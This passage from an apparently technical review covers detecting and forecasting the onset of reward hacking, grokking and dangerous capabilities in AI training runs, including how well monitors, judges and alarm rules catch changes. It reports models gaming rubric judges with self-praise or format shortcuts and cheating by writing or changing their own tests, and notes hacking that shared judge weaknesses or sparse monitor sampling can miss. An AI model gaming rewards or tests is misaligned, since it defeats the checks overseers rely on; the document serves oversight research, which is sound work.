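| HealthBench, wording | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | No alert |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | No alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | No alert |
| Total distance from points | | 120 | 198 | 217 (three runs) |
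| Total distance from intervals | | 11 | 80 | 172 (three runs) |

*Estimated onset, in training steps, with Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model in all three detectors.*

RHDA's dates are off from the reference points by a total of 120 steps, 82 of which come from the VerInstruct format run. When the researchers asked the model for each shortcut directly, it produced this format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the others. This may be why the format spread so gradually. RHDA's estimate of step 383 is well inside the reference interval, so its error is 82 steps when measured from the reference point and zero when measured from the interval.

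For a gradual change, the interval is a fairer target than the reference point. All six reference points are at the start of their intervals or one step after it, so scoring by distance from the point penalises estimates that fall later in the interval. But a 142-step interval is easy to hit, which partly explains RHDA's total of 11.

The comparison with Claude Code on Qwen3.5-plus is the most informative because both methods used the same model and log. RHDA was closer to the reference point in four runs, equally close in one and further away in one. Its median error was 6.5 steps, against 18.5 for Claude Code. RHDA's lower total error comes entirely from the VerInstruct wording run; without that run, its total is 104 steps and Claude Code's is 94. Winning four of five untied comparisons is weak evidence, since two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven 38% of the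 time.

Repeating the same analysis can give quite different onset steps. With Qwen3.5-397B as its underlying model, RHDA put the onset of reward hacking in the VerInstruct wording run at step 157 in the main results but at step 115 in a case study. That 42-step difference is more than half the gap between the RHDA and Claude Code totals. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the main results as averages over repeated attempts in one place and as representative attempts in another. If the researchers chose representative attempts by judgement, the choice could have affected the ranking.

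A method can locate the onset of reward hacking accurately but misidentify the problem. In the HealthBench self-praise run, RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B placed the onset one step off but labelled the problem as a fixed format instead of self-praise. It may have detected another change that happened at the same time. A developer who relied on that label could fix the wrong part of the reward.

### What the stepwise monitor's misses mean

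The monitor missed all three HealthBench runs, and the researchers conclude that reading the model's reasoning can't reliably replace searching the log. Both methods were noncausal, meaning that they used data from later in the run. The monitor sampled 16 evenly spaced steps from the whole run and chose the earliest suspicious step that later steps supported. Its misses therefore don't show how much the later data helped.

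RHDA also had access to the rewards, chose which steps to read, and could measure a pattern across thousands of outputs, while the monitor had no access to the rewards and read only three outputs per sampled step. If 20% of outputs contain the shortcut, a random sample of three has a 51% chance of containing none. The monitor's sampled steps were also about 42 steps apart in the 631-step wording run, which limited how precisely it could date a change. The same monitor might do much better if it read 50 outputs at each of 100 steps.

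A cleaner test would run the same agent on a growing log, first with the outputs up to step 20, then up to step 40, and so on. The step of its first alert would give its detection delay. Comparing its first estimate of the onset with the one from the complete log would show what the later data added. The published results contain no detection delays, so they show how well RHDA can reconstruct an onset but not whether it could have raised an alert in time.

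### False alarms and the small sample

CHERRL produced two runs without hacking, and the appendices plot their rewards but give no detector results for them. Every run in the comparison contained hacking, so a detector that always raises an alert would not be penalised for it. Even if RHDA had raised no alert on either clean run, its false alarm rate per run could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper bound below 10% would take about 30 clean runs without an alert.

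A language model's judgements about reward hacking are worth checking. *BenchShield* (2026) asked a model to identify reward hacking in 40 agent transcripts from 26 tasks, judging each transcript on its own. By majority vote over three attempts, the model flagged 62.5% of the legitimate transcripts and missed 65% of the hacked ones. An agent that can compare early and late outputs has more evidence, but it also has more chances to mistake a harmless change for hacking.

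Some of the Claude Code estimates look like false alarms of this kind. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code placed the onset in the HealthBench self-praise run at step 158, 302 steps before the reference point, because answers were getting longer. But the reference covers only the shortcut that the researchers added, so the model may really have been exploiting a preference for long answers at that point. The clean judge is also a language model with its own weaknesses. Across 24 sampled steps, the average difference between its scores and human scores was 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is reasonable agreement but doesn't rule out a weakness that the model later exploits.

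*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a better scoring scheme. Training conditions change at a known point, and the detector is scored on its delay, the number of alarms before the change, and the number of repeated alarms after it. A more sensitive setting detected changes sooner but raised many more early alarms. The CHERRL comparison measures total distance from the onset, which can't show this trade-off.

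Each of CHERRL's six onset dates also comes from a single run, one for each combination of dataset and shortcut at the main bonus size. In both datasets, hacking began earlier when the shortcut was more strongly associated with good answers at the start of training. For VerInstruct, the odds of finding the shortcut were 0.53 times as high in good answers as in poor ones for self-praise, 0.86 times for format and 1.09 times for wording. Hacking began at steps 478, 301 and 116 respectively. The researchers suggest that training reinforces such a shortcut along with the good answers. This is plausible, but *SimHack* found that chance in training also affects the onset. Several seeds per combination would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

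### Flaws that nobody planted

CHERRL adds its four shortcuts one at a time, and all of them leave visible traces in the text. One group of RHDA's tools looks for signs of known shortcuts, so it should help most with those. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that watching for known symptoms one by one can't keep up with a model that keeps finding new ways to hack its reward. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the CHERRL results yet, but other work from 2026 tracks hacking that arises without an added flaw.

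A common approach is to compare the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested the model every 20 steps and had both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. If one judge is always more generous by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a growing gap suggests hacking. The method can miss hacking that exploits a weakness both judges share.

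The same approach can show when the harm began. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on medical questions with a weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint. Knowing the peak helps in choosing which checkpoint to keep, but the peak could be identified only after the score fell, and the model may have started exploiting the judge well before step 200.

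Searching the model's behaviour can also reveal changes that comparing rewards would miss. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that earned a small reward for each message and learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The researchers found this while following up patterns in the model's internal activity. They studied a single environment and left monitoring live runs to future work.

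*Hodoscope* (2026) comes closer to RHDA's first step, because it looks for kinds of action that are common in one group of transcripts and rare in another. It compared GPT-5's actions on ordinary programming tasks with its actions on tasks it could pass only by cheating, and found several ways of cheating, including changing the tests. Comparing transcripts from early and late training steps in the same way might reveal a new shortcut without a list of known ones, but a second search would still be needed to find when it began.

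## Indirect signals and forecasts of the onset

Test scores and transcripts show a change only once it affects the model's behaviour. Signals inside the model or in the training loss might appear sooner. But a signal can serve as a warning only if it works on runs that were not used to choose it, and some of the best-known examples do not meet this condition.

### Progress measures from finished runs

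Grokking is the clearest case of a change that began long before the test score moved. A small network first memorises its training examples, so training accuracy reaches 100% while accuracy on new examples stays low. Much later, test accuracy jumps too. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in a one-layer network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

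The researchers worked out from the finished weights how the network adds. It turns the numbers a and b into angles, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score based on

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over five values of k, the key frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost a tie, but an answer that comes close at one frequency usually falls well behind at another.

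Nanda and colleagues used this to define two measures of progress. Restricted loss is calculated from only the parts of the network's output at the key frequencies, so it falls as the network learns to add this way. Excluded loss is calculated on the training examples with those parts removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. In the main run, the network memorised until epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, while the ordinary test loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after that, about 8,000 epochs after the change began, as weight decay (a steady pressure towards smaller weights) removed the memorised answers.

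Nobody could have given this warning during the run, because both measures use key frequencies that come from the finished network. The measures are therefore noncausal even when a researcher applies them to an early checkpoint. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no way to predict when the jump will come. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically study the completed mechanism first and then go back to earlier checkpoints.

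*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar order of events in masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. Some attention heads in these models come to follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This structure appeared over a short period of pretraining, along with a steep drop in the loss, and the models' grammatical abilities improved afterwards. When the researchers suppressed the structure during training, those abilities did not develop properly, which is good evidence that the structure is a real precursor, though the researchers had to know which structure to look for.

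### Signals tested on new runs

Later work looks for signals that don't depend on a finished model. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that reveal hidden progress without analysis of the task but are harder to interpret. *ILDR* (2026) points out that the overall size of the weights, a popular signal for grokking, usually changes at or after the jump. It proposes measuring how cleanly the network's internal representations separate the possible answers.

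A signal's lead time depends on how onset is defined. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) dates grokking to the point where test accuracy stays at 98% or more for three evaluations in a row. A signal can more easily precede this late point than the first improvement. On the slow S-curve used to compare definitions of onset, a signal at checkpoint 50 would come 20 checkpoints before the curve crosses 0.50 but five checkpoints after it first departs from the baseline.

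*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tests its detector on new seeds, with five runs that grokked and 12 that did not. The lead was 574 steps, with an interval from −226 to 2,426, counting only the grokking runs that set off an alarm. The detector may therefore give useful notice or none.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies stricter tests to the copying skill of induction heads. An induction head continues "A B … A" with B by finding the token that followed the first A. It depends on an earlier head that looks at the previous token, which marks B as coming after A. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only the random seed, and set an alarm to go off when this previous-token head reached a fixed strength. Copying emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975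 steps after the alarm.

The alarm ranked the runs from earliest to latest onset almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The step at which the training loss fell below a threshold did equally well, once Howe had picked the best threshold with hindsight. But the loss was falling as the skill appeared, so it gave a median of only 50 steps' notice and was useless as a warning despite its almost perfect correlation with the onset.

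Before training any new models, Howe set a rule that copying would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule was right for all 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. But it fails when the learning rate changes. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and copying 2.3 times as long.

The replacement rule puts the onset at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and it was right for all five runs at a new learning rate. This test was much easier to pass because the predicted interval is wider. For an alarm at step 5,500, it spans 1,375 steps instead of 300, which is not much narrower than the spread of onsets in the original 30 runs.

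Howe tested the alarm on models that could not learn to copy, because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and it did not go off. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself. The previous-token head formed even though the models could not learn to copy, and the alarm went off in all ten runs. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour at the same evaluation. The combined rule raised no false alarms in 33 runs where copying was impossible, so its false alarm rate on such runs is probably below 9%.

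Another of Howe's signals shows why the fresh runs were necessary. It required no knowledge of the mechanism and seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but it raised false alarms on fresh runs. It had been responding mostly to Howe's own changes to the training method.

Public models show the same order of events. In OLMo 2, the previous-token head is present at 1 billion training tokens, and copying first appears at the 21-billion-token checkpoint. That gap is too wide to measure how long before copying the head forms. The larger obstacle to forecasting is that most abilities developers worry about have no known precursor, unlike copying, which is an elementary skill.

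### A decline that the signals missed

Even when developers know of no precursor to a change, they can watch the training loss and general statistics of the model's internal activity, which require no labelled test. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) checked whether these signals reveal a change whose date was already known.

Kakati trained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The training was self-supervised, meaning that the encoder learned without labels to give two versions of the same image similar features. A simulator produced the images from three known factors, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted a linear formula to predict the factors from the features, then measured the share of the factors' variation that the formula explained on new images. Kakati calls this share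 readability.

In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Across the 28 declining runs in the wider study, median readability was 0.97 at the peak and 0.77 at the end. The training loss kept falling. Kakati tracked eleven label-free signals, including the loss, and compared declining runs with other runs that used the same settings. After the onset of the decline, eight of the eleven signals had consistently better values in the declining runs. At the checkpoint with the lowest loss, readability was a median of 0.21 below its peak, no better than at the last checkpoint.

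Kakati then applied three alarm rules to every signal: the CUSUM, the closely related Page–Hinkley rule and the exponential average. The thresholds came from separate runs that had not declined. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the onset. The test covered 26 declines and 13 runs without one.

| Signal | Timely alarms, of 26 | False alarms, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
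| TwoNN (number of dimensions that the features fill) | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| α-ReQ (how unevenly the features vary) | 9 | 5 |
| SIGReg (distance from a normal distribution) | 9 | 2 |
| LiDAR with the wrong image groups | 23 to 25 | 0 or 1 |

*The three best signals, each with its best alarm rule, and a variant that Kakati computed by mistake.*

Even 9 out of 26 overstates SIGReg's performance, because it is the best result from up to about 160 combinations of signal, alarm rule and way of setting the threshold. Some alarms would also be timely by chance. Kakati saved a checkpoint every ten epochs, so an alarm at any of three checkpoints counted as timely. A single alarm at a random checkpoint would be timely about 11% of the time in the 300-epoch series and 23% in those cut at 150 epochs, which supplied six of SIGReg's nine successes.

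The last row of the table suggests that missed declines are due more to the signals than to the alarm rules, because the rules could find the decline when the signal responded to it. LiDAR measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread across the features. Each group should contain versions of the same image, but Kakati's first attempt kept only the energy fixed within a group and let the shape vary. The CUSUM and the exponential average caught nearly every decline with these groups, but at most one with the correct groups.

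The mistaken version can't be used as a monitor, because that would require knowing which factor is the energy and being able to change the shape separately. Its value also rose during the decline, so anyone who read it as a quality score would have thought quality was improving.

Ordinary signals miss the decline, plausibly because they mostly describe the overall spread of 96 features, which can become more even while one piece of information fades. In the runs that Kakati examined most closely, one combination of the three factors became hard to read while the others stayed readable.

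Kakati acknowledges that testing three standard rules, with thresholds from a different kind of image, can't show that the decline is undetectable, since a better rule might find it in the same signals. The study uses one image generator, small encoders and a simplified training method. Only three of ten runs declined with the recommended weight on one term of the loss, and none of ten declined with a different method, which trains the encoder to fill in hidden parts of the image. Kakati also notes that lower readability doesn't prove the encoder lost the information, since another kind of readout might recover it.

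The onset rule also has weaknesses. It marks the point where readability has fallen by a fifth of its total drop, so it depends on the end of the run, and Kakati chose it after looking at most of the runs. These weaknesses could shift individual dates, but they wouldn't explain why most signals kept improving long after the onset.

### Forecasting reward hacking before a run

A developer may be able to estimate the onset before training starts. *SimHack* estimates it for models that learn to program by reinforcement learning and can cheat by writing their own tests. It defines onset as the first step at which the model cheats in at least half of the sampled attempts. The starting rate of cheating predicts onset poorly. Some models with a low starting rate reached the threshold sooner than others with a higher one.

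The simulator ignores the model's weights and tracks only its behaviour:

1. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else. The first values come from testing the starting model.
2. At each step, it takes the problems that the training recipe schedules and draws random outcomes from these probabilities.
3. It updates the probabilities for every problem. Rewarded hacks on one problem can make hacking more likely on others, by amounts that the simulator learned from earlier real runs.

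The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, which differed in learning rate, order of problems and number of attempts per problem. Each prediction came from 100 simulated runs. For comparison, they also predicted the onset from five real runs of each recipe.

| | SimHack | Five real runs |
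|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss on the early end of the distribution (20th percentile) | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A simulation can predict onset better than real runs of the same recipe because onsets vary between seeds, which makes the median of a few real runs noisy. The researchers repeatedly split ten real runs per recipe in half and used the median of one half to predict the median of the other, with an average error of 23.5%. A prediction exactly halfway between the two medians would have half that error, 11.8%. If the researchers scored SimHack against the same held-out halves, its error is hardly larger than the noise in the test.

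For runs that never reached the threshold, the researchers recorded the final step as the onset, although the true onset would have come later or not at all. This probably explains why one recipe, with a low learning rate, has an error of exactly zero for both methods. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs, so SimHack keeps its advantage. That advantage nearly disappears at the early end of the distribution, which is the part that matters most to a developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over.

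The researchers also designed orders of training problems that might delay hacking, used the simulator's forecasts to choose four, and trained real models on them. The average onset of hacking was 96.6% later than with four standard orders. The researchers report no real runs of the rejected designs, so some of the delay may come from the designs themselves rather than from the simulator's choice among them.

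SimHack's ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. SimHack also requires measuring the starting model's behaviour on each problem, for which the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. That is about a million answers, roughly as many as 20 training runs generate, but the measurement can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same model. The forecast covers only problems and a loophole that were in the earlier runs, so it cannot predict a kind of hacking that nobody has seen yet.

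### Using a forecast in an alarm

A forecast like SimHack's can also make an alarm more sensitive when a change is likely. Shiryaev's alarm rule includes a prior probability that the change comes at the next checkpoint, and the earlier example set this to 1% throughout. Simulated runs can supply a value for each checkpoint instead:

h(t) = (simulated onsets at t)/(simulated onsets at t or later).

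Runs that end without an onset count as later ones. If p is the current probability that the change has already happened, the rule first raises it to allow for a new change,

q = p + (1 − p) h(t),

and then multiplies the odds q/(1 − q) by the likelihood ratio of the newest score.

In the running example, a score of 0.30 has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Suppose three consecutive checkpoints have this score, and the probability that a change has already happened before them is zero. Suppose also that 40 of 100 simulated runs have not yet had an onset, and that four of them have one at each of the next three checkpoints. The prior for the first checkpoint is then 4/40, or 10%.

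| Prior per checkpoint | After one score | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (forecast says too early) | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% (no forecast) | 4% | 20% | 54% |
| 10% to 12.5% (forecast says likely) | 33% | 75% | 94% |

*Probability that the success rate has already jumped from 0.20 to 0.25.*

A forecast that sets the prior ten times too low delays the alarm by about 4.6 evaluations in this example, because the scores have to provide ten times as much evidence. If the prior is zero, no score can raise the probability. With 100 simulations, many checkpoints will have no simulated onset, so the developer should spread the simulated onsets over neighbouring checkpoints and set a minimum prior, such as 0.2%.

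The prior must also describe the same event that the alarm is meant to detect. SimHack's published onset is the point where the model hacks in half of its attempts, and an alarm for a small increase should go off long before that. The simulator produces the whole curve of the hacking rate, so a developer can take an earlier onset from each simulated run. The prior will help little if the log already has labels for 256 attempts per step, as in most of these runs, because sampling noise is then at most about 3 percentage points. It will help more with tests that are expensive or have few questions.

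A developer can use a precursor to update the prior for the onset during the run. For example, after an alarm from Howe's previous-token head at step 5,500, the developer could put most of the prior probability between steps 6,100 and 7,500.

### Pretraining loss as an index of coming abilities

In November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers track and publish one number for their pretrained models. This is the log-perplexity, the average loss per token on text that the model did not train on. A value of 0.70 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%, taking the geometric mean. OpenAI measures it on its own internal code and reports these levels:

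| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not reached; OpenAI expects further major abilities |

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He also doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for it today. The table records what has already happened, much like a progress measure from a finished run. A developer can use it to guess that something new will appear as the loss falls, but not to work out which ability to test for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, made the same point when he said that nobody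 had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him on the blog thezvi, adds that loss and ability would be correlated anyway, because everything has been improving over time.

The loss also doesn't reflect much of what changes after pretraining. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing similar values for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years of progress separate them. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning and other later training. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Pretraining loss therefore can't be used to date the onset of an ability that grows during reinforcement learning.

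Comparisons between companies need care because log-perplexity is averaged per token. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67. The second would seem to have passed OpenAI's next window without being any better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text removes this difference. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's tokens and evaluation set, which gave a log-perplexity of 0.819.

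Within a single run, the tokenizer and the evaluation text stay the same, so the loss is a more reliable index of ability. Du and colleagues found that abilities appear once the loss reaches a threshold, which supports this use. But a threshold from earlier models predicts only roughly when a familiar ability will appear, and a smooth average loss can conceal sudden changes in individual skills, as the POLCA results showed.

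Pachocki's main proposal depends less on forecasting. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. Such a limit can be useful even if nobody knows which ability would appear beyond it. Later training would still need separate limits, because otherwise a developer could stay above the agreed loss and gain the same abilities through reinforcement learning.

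## How often to evaluate

A forecast can make an alarm more sensitive, but the alarm still can't go off until the next evaluation. In the running example, the CUSUM takes about ten evaluations to detect the jump. The changed model therefore trains for about 10,000 steps before the alarm if the developer tests a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and about 100,000 if they test every 10,000.

The delay in training steps has three parts. The wait for the next evaluation averages half an interval if the change is equally likely to come at any point between two tests. The scores then have to build up enough evidence, so an alarm that needs n evaluations adds another n − 1 intervals. Finally, someone has to run the last test, check the result and act on it. Altogether,

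delay = (n − ½) × interval + processing time.

With n = 10.4 and an interval of 1,000 steps, the delay before processing is 9,900 steps. If a training step takes 30 seconds and processing takes 12 hours, processing adds 1,440 steps. Processing matters more when the change is large enough to see in a single test, because the delay before processing is then only 500 steps on average.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

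Suppose the developer can afford N questions per interval and splits them equally over m checkpoints. Each score then has a variance of mp(1 − p)/N + b², where b is the standard deviation of the between-checkpoint noise. A score's average evidence for a jump of size δ is δ² divided by twice this variance, so the m scores together give

δ²/(2(p(1 − p)/N + b²/m)).

Splitting the questions leaves the sampling noise unchanged but averages out more of the between-checkpoint noise.

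In the running example, one test of 100 questions gives 0.50 units of evidence per interval, and four tests of 25 questions give 0.68, or 37% more. Splitting the 100 questions further cannot raise the gain over a single test above 56%, because the sampling noise remains.

| Schedule | Evidence per 1,000 steps | Mean delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions every 4,000 steps | 0.24 | 16,500 |
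| 200 questions every 2,000 steps | 0.37 | 12,000 |
| 100 questions every 1,000 steps | 0.50 | 10,000 |
| 25 questions every 250 steps | 0.68 | 8,000 |
| 10 questions every 100 steps | 0.74 | 7,500 |

*Approximate delay of a CUSUM before processing time, with one false alarm per 930,000 steps on average. All five schedules use the same number of questions.*

Going from one test to four shortens the delay by about 20%. The gain is smaller than you would expect from the extra evidence, partly because more tests give more chances of a false alarm, so the developer has to raise the threshold.

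Splitting the questions across several checkpoints helps more when the developer can ask more questions, because between-checkpoint noise then makes up most of the total noise. With 900 questions per interval, four tests of 225 give 2.7 times as much evidence as one test of 900.

The running example assumes that all questions are equally hard. If they aren't, using a different 25 questions each time would make the score vary even if the model hadn't changed. The developer can avoid this by dividing the test into four fixed sets, using them in turn, and comparing each set's score only with earlier scores on the same set.

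### When small tests don't pay

The gain from splitting depends on the noise being independent from one checkpoint to the next, but checkpoints closer together are more likely to share the same fluctuation. Suppose the between-checkpoint noise has a correlation of 0.5 at a distance of 1,000 steps, as in the earlier CUSUM example, and the correlation decays exponentially with distance. The correlation at 250 steps is then 0.84, and four small tests give only about 2% more evidence than one large one.

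**Fixed costs.** Each test also has costs that don't depend on its length, such as loading the weights and starting the software. If these cost as much as c questions, the test size that gives the most evidence for the money is

n = √(c p(1 − p))/b.

The best test size doesn't depend on the budget or on the size of the jump, so a developer with more money should test more often rather than use longer tests. If the fixed cost of a test equals the cost of 25 questions, the best size in the running example is 67 questions. One test of 100 questions then costs as much as 125 questions. Four tests at the same total cost would have only 25 questions between them, and the evidence would fall by more than 60%.

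**Long agentic tasks.** In some tests, the model works on its own for hours, for example to break into a simulated computer network. If all the attempts run in parallel, five take about as long as fifty, so running fewer doesn't produce a result sooner. The developer also learns little from so few attempts. All five will fail 33% of the time if the success rate is 20%, and 24% of the time if it rises to 25%.

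Long tasks are also expensive. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Doubling a task's length roughly doubled the cost of running a model on it. At that rate, one attempt at a 12-day task costs as much as about 1,000 attempts at 17-minute tasks. A developer can therefore afford to run short tasks often but has to choose carefully when to run long ones.

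### Adaptive schedules

An adaptive schedule uses tests that need few resources throughout the run and adds more resource-intensive ones when they are most likely to be informative. In the running example, the developer could lower the CUSUM threshold from 5 to 3 and treat a crossing as a weak alarm. A weak alarm comes an average of 6.4 evaluations after a real jump, and about once every 120 evaluations when nothing has changed.

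After a weak alarm, the developer saves four checkpoints over the next 1,000 steps and tests each on 225 questions. The mean of the four scores has a standard error of 2.0 points. If the developer confirms the alarm when this mean is at least 2.3 points above the baseline, about one in eight false alarms is confirmed, which makes confirmed false alarms as rare as false alarms were with a threshold of 5. The larger test confirms about 90% of real jumps. If it doesn't confirm an alarm, the sum restarts from zero. The mean delay falls from about 10,000 steps to about 7,700, and the developer uses only 7% more questions.

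Retesting the checkpoints that set off the alarm would be less reliable than testing new ones, because it doesn't remove between-checkpoint noise, which makes up 36% of the noise variance in the running example. If the last four scores average 6.25 points above the baseline and there has been no lasting change, on average 2.25 of those points are a real but temporary fluctuation. Retesting would confirm nearly half of such false alarms. Testing new checkpoints avoids this problem, provided the fluctuation has passed by then.

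OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar system for monitoring transcripts. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

A forecast of when a change will begin can also guide the spacing of checkpoints. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and 100 checkpoints, and the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a large change will come in one particular quarter. If the developer puts 80 checkpoints in that quarter and spreads the other 20 evenly over the rest of the run, the expected wait between the change and the next checkpoint is 500 steps, the same as with even spacing. The shorter wait in the likely quarter is offset by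 the much longer wait in the other three.

The expected wait is shortest when the density of checkpoints is proportional to the square root of the probability density of the onset. In this example, that puts 54 checkpoints in the likely quarter and 46 elsewhere, for an expected wait of about 350 steps. A forecast therefore justifies placing checkpoints closer together where a change is likely, but not as close as they would be if their density were proportional to the probability density itself. Spacing them evenly is safer if the forecast is unreliable.

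### Models of detection lag

Noise can delay detection, and so can the lack of a test that can detect the danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this problem. They place all dangerous capabilities on a single scale and write y(t) for the model's true level at time t. They estimate y(t) as the highest level that any test has detected. A test for a level above y(t) always comes out negative, and a test for a lower level may miss the capability.

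Let r(u) be the sensitivity of the tests at level u, meaning the rate at which they detect danger there. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level y is the chance that every test between y and y(t) misses:

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y(t).

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate is on average about 1/k below the true level, once the true level is well above zero. Without false positives, the estimate can't exceed the true level, so the bias is negative as Bova and colleagues define it (the expected estimate minus the true level), although they call it positive.

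The expected lag is the average time between the model passing a danger threshold and the estimate of its danger passing it. Bova and colleagues give an example in which danger is scored from 0 to 10 and rises by one level per time step, with the threshold at 5. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The expected lag is 0.5 time steps for the more sensitive tests and 1.5 for the less sensitive ones, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these figures. The less sensitive tests never detect the crossing in about 8% of cases. The average leaves those cases out, so a fourfold difference in sensitivity produces only a threefold difference in lag.

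This average can be misleading. When the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker tests miss the crossing 40% of the time, but their expected lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27. The lag falls because many of the late detections have become misses, which the average leaves out, and not because the tests are faster. Anyone who reports an expected lag should also report the chance of a miss.

Bova and colleagues conclude that developers should divide their budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for much higher levels. Without the tests for higher levels, progress can overtake testing, and without the tests near the current level, developers get little warning that the model is approaching the threshold. They also argue that competition between developers reduces investment in new tests, and that starting late makes catching up more expensive.

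Bova and colleagues also assume that a test's result doesn't change once the model has passed the level it tests for. Under that assumption, repeating a test that missed the capability gives no new evidence, so testing more often reduces only the wait for the next evaluation, and any further improvement requires better tests. In the running example, every evaluation adds some evidence. Real evaluations probably fall between these extremes. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and don't estimate the sensitivity of any real test.

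Bova's 2025 paper uses data instead of an abstract scale, and examines what happens when the budget is too small. It simulates a test every three months from 2025 to 2030, with the length of task that models can handle doubling every seven months. The full test ranges from tasks the model completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. When money is short, the developer drops the longest tasks first. Because a task twice as long costs twice as much, halving the budget removes only about the top doubling of task length, and cutting it to 10% of the full amount removes a little over three doublings.

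Bova compares two estimators, with the danger threshold at tasks of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days:

- The logistic estimator fits a curve of success rate against task length and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time.
- The weighted score adds up the success rates at different lengths and gives more weight to longer tasks.

The logistic estimator detected the crossing on time even with large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the crossing late and became more likely to miss it for the whole period. Part of the reason is that a model can't earn points on long tasks that the developer has removed, but the threshold for the score stays the same.

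Bova recommends wider use of the logistic estimator, but the comparison is biased towards it because the simulated models follow a logistic curve by construction, so extrapolating from shorter tasks works. A real model might fail at long tasks for reasons that short ones don't reveal. The assumed pace of progress also looks slow now. In its January 2026 update, METR estimated that the task length models can handle has doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, it doubles between two quarterly tests.

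### What developers commit to

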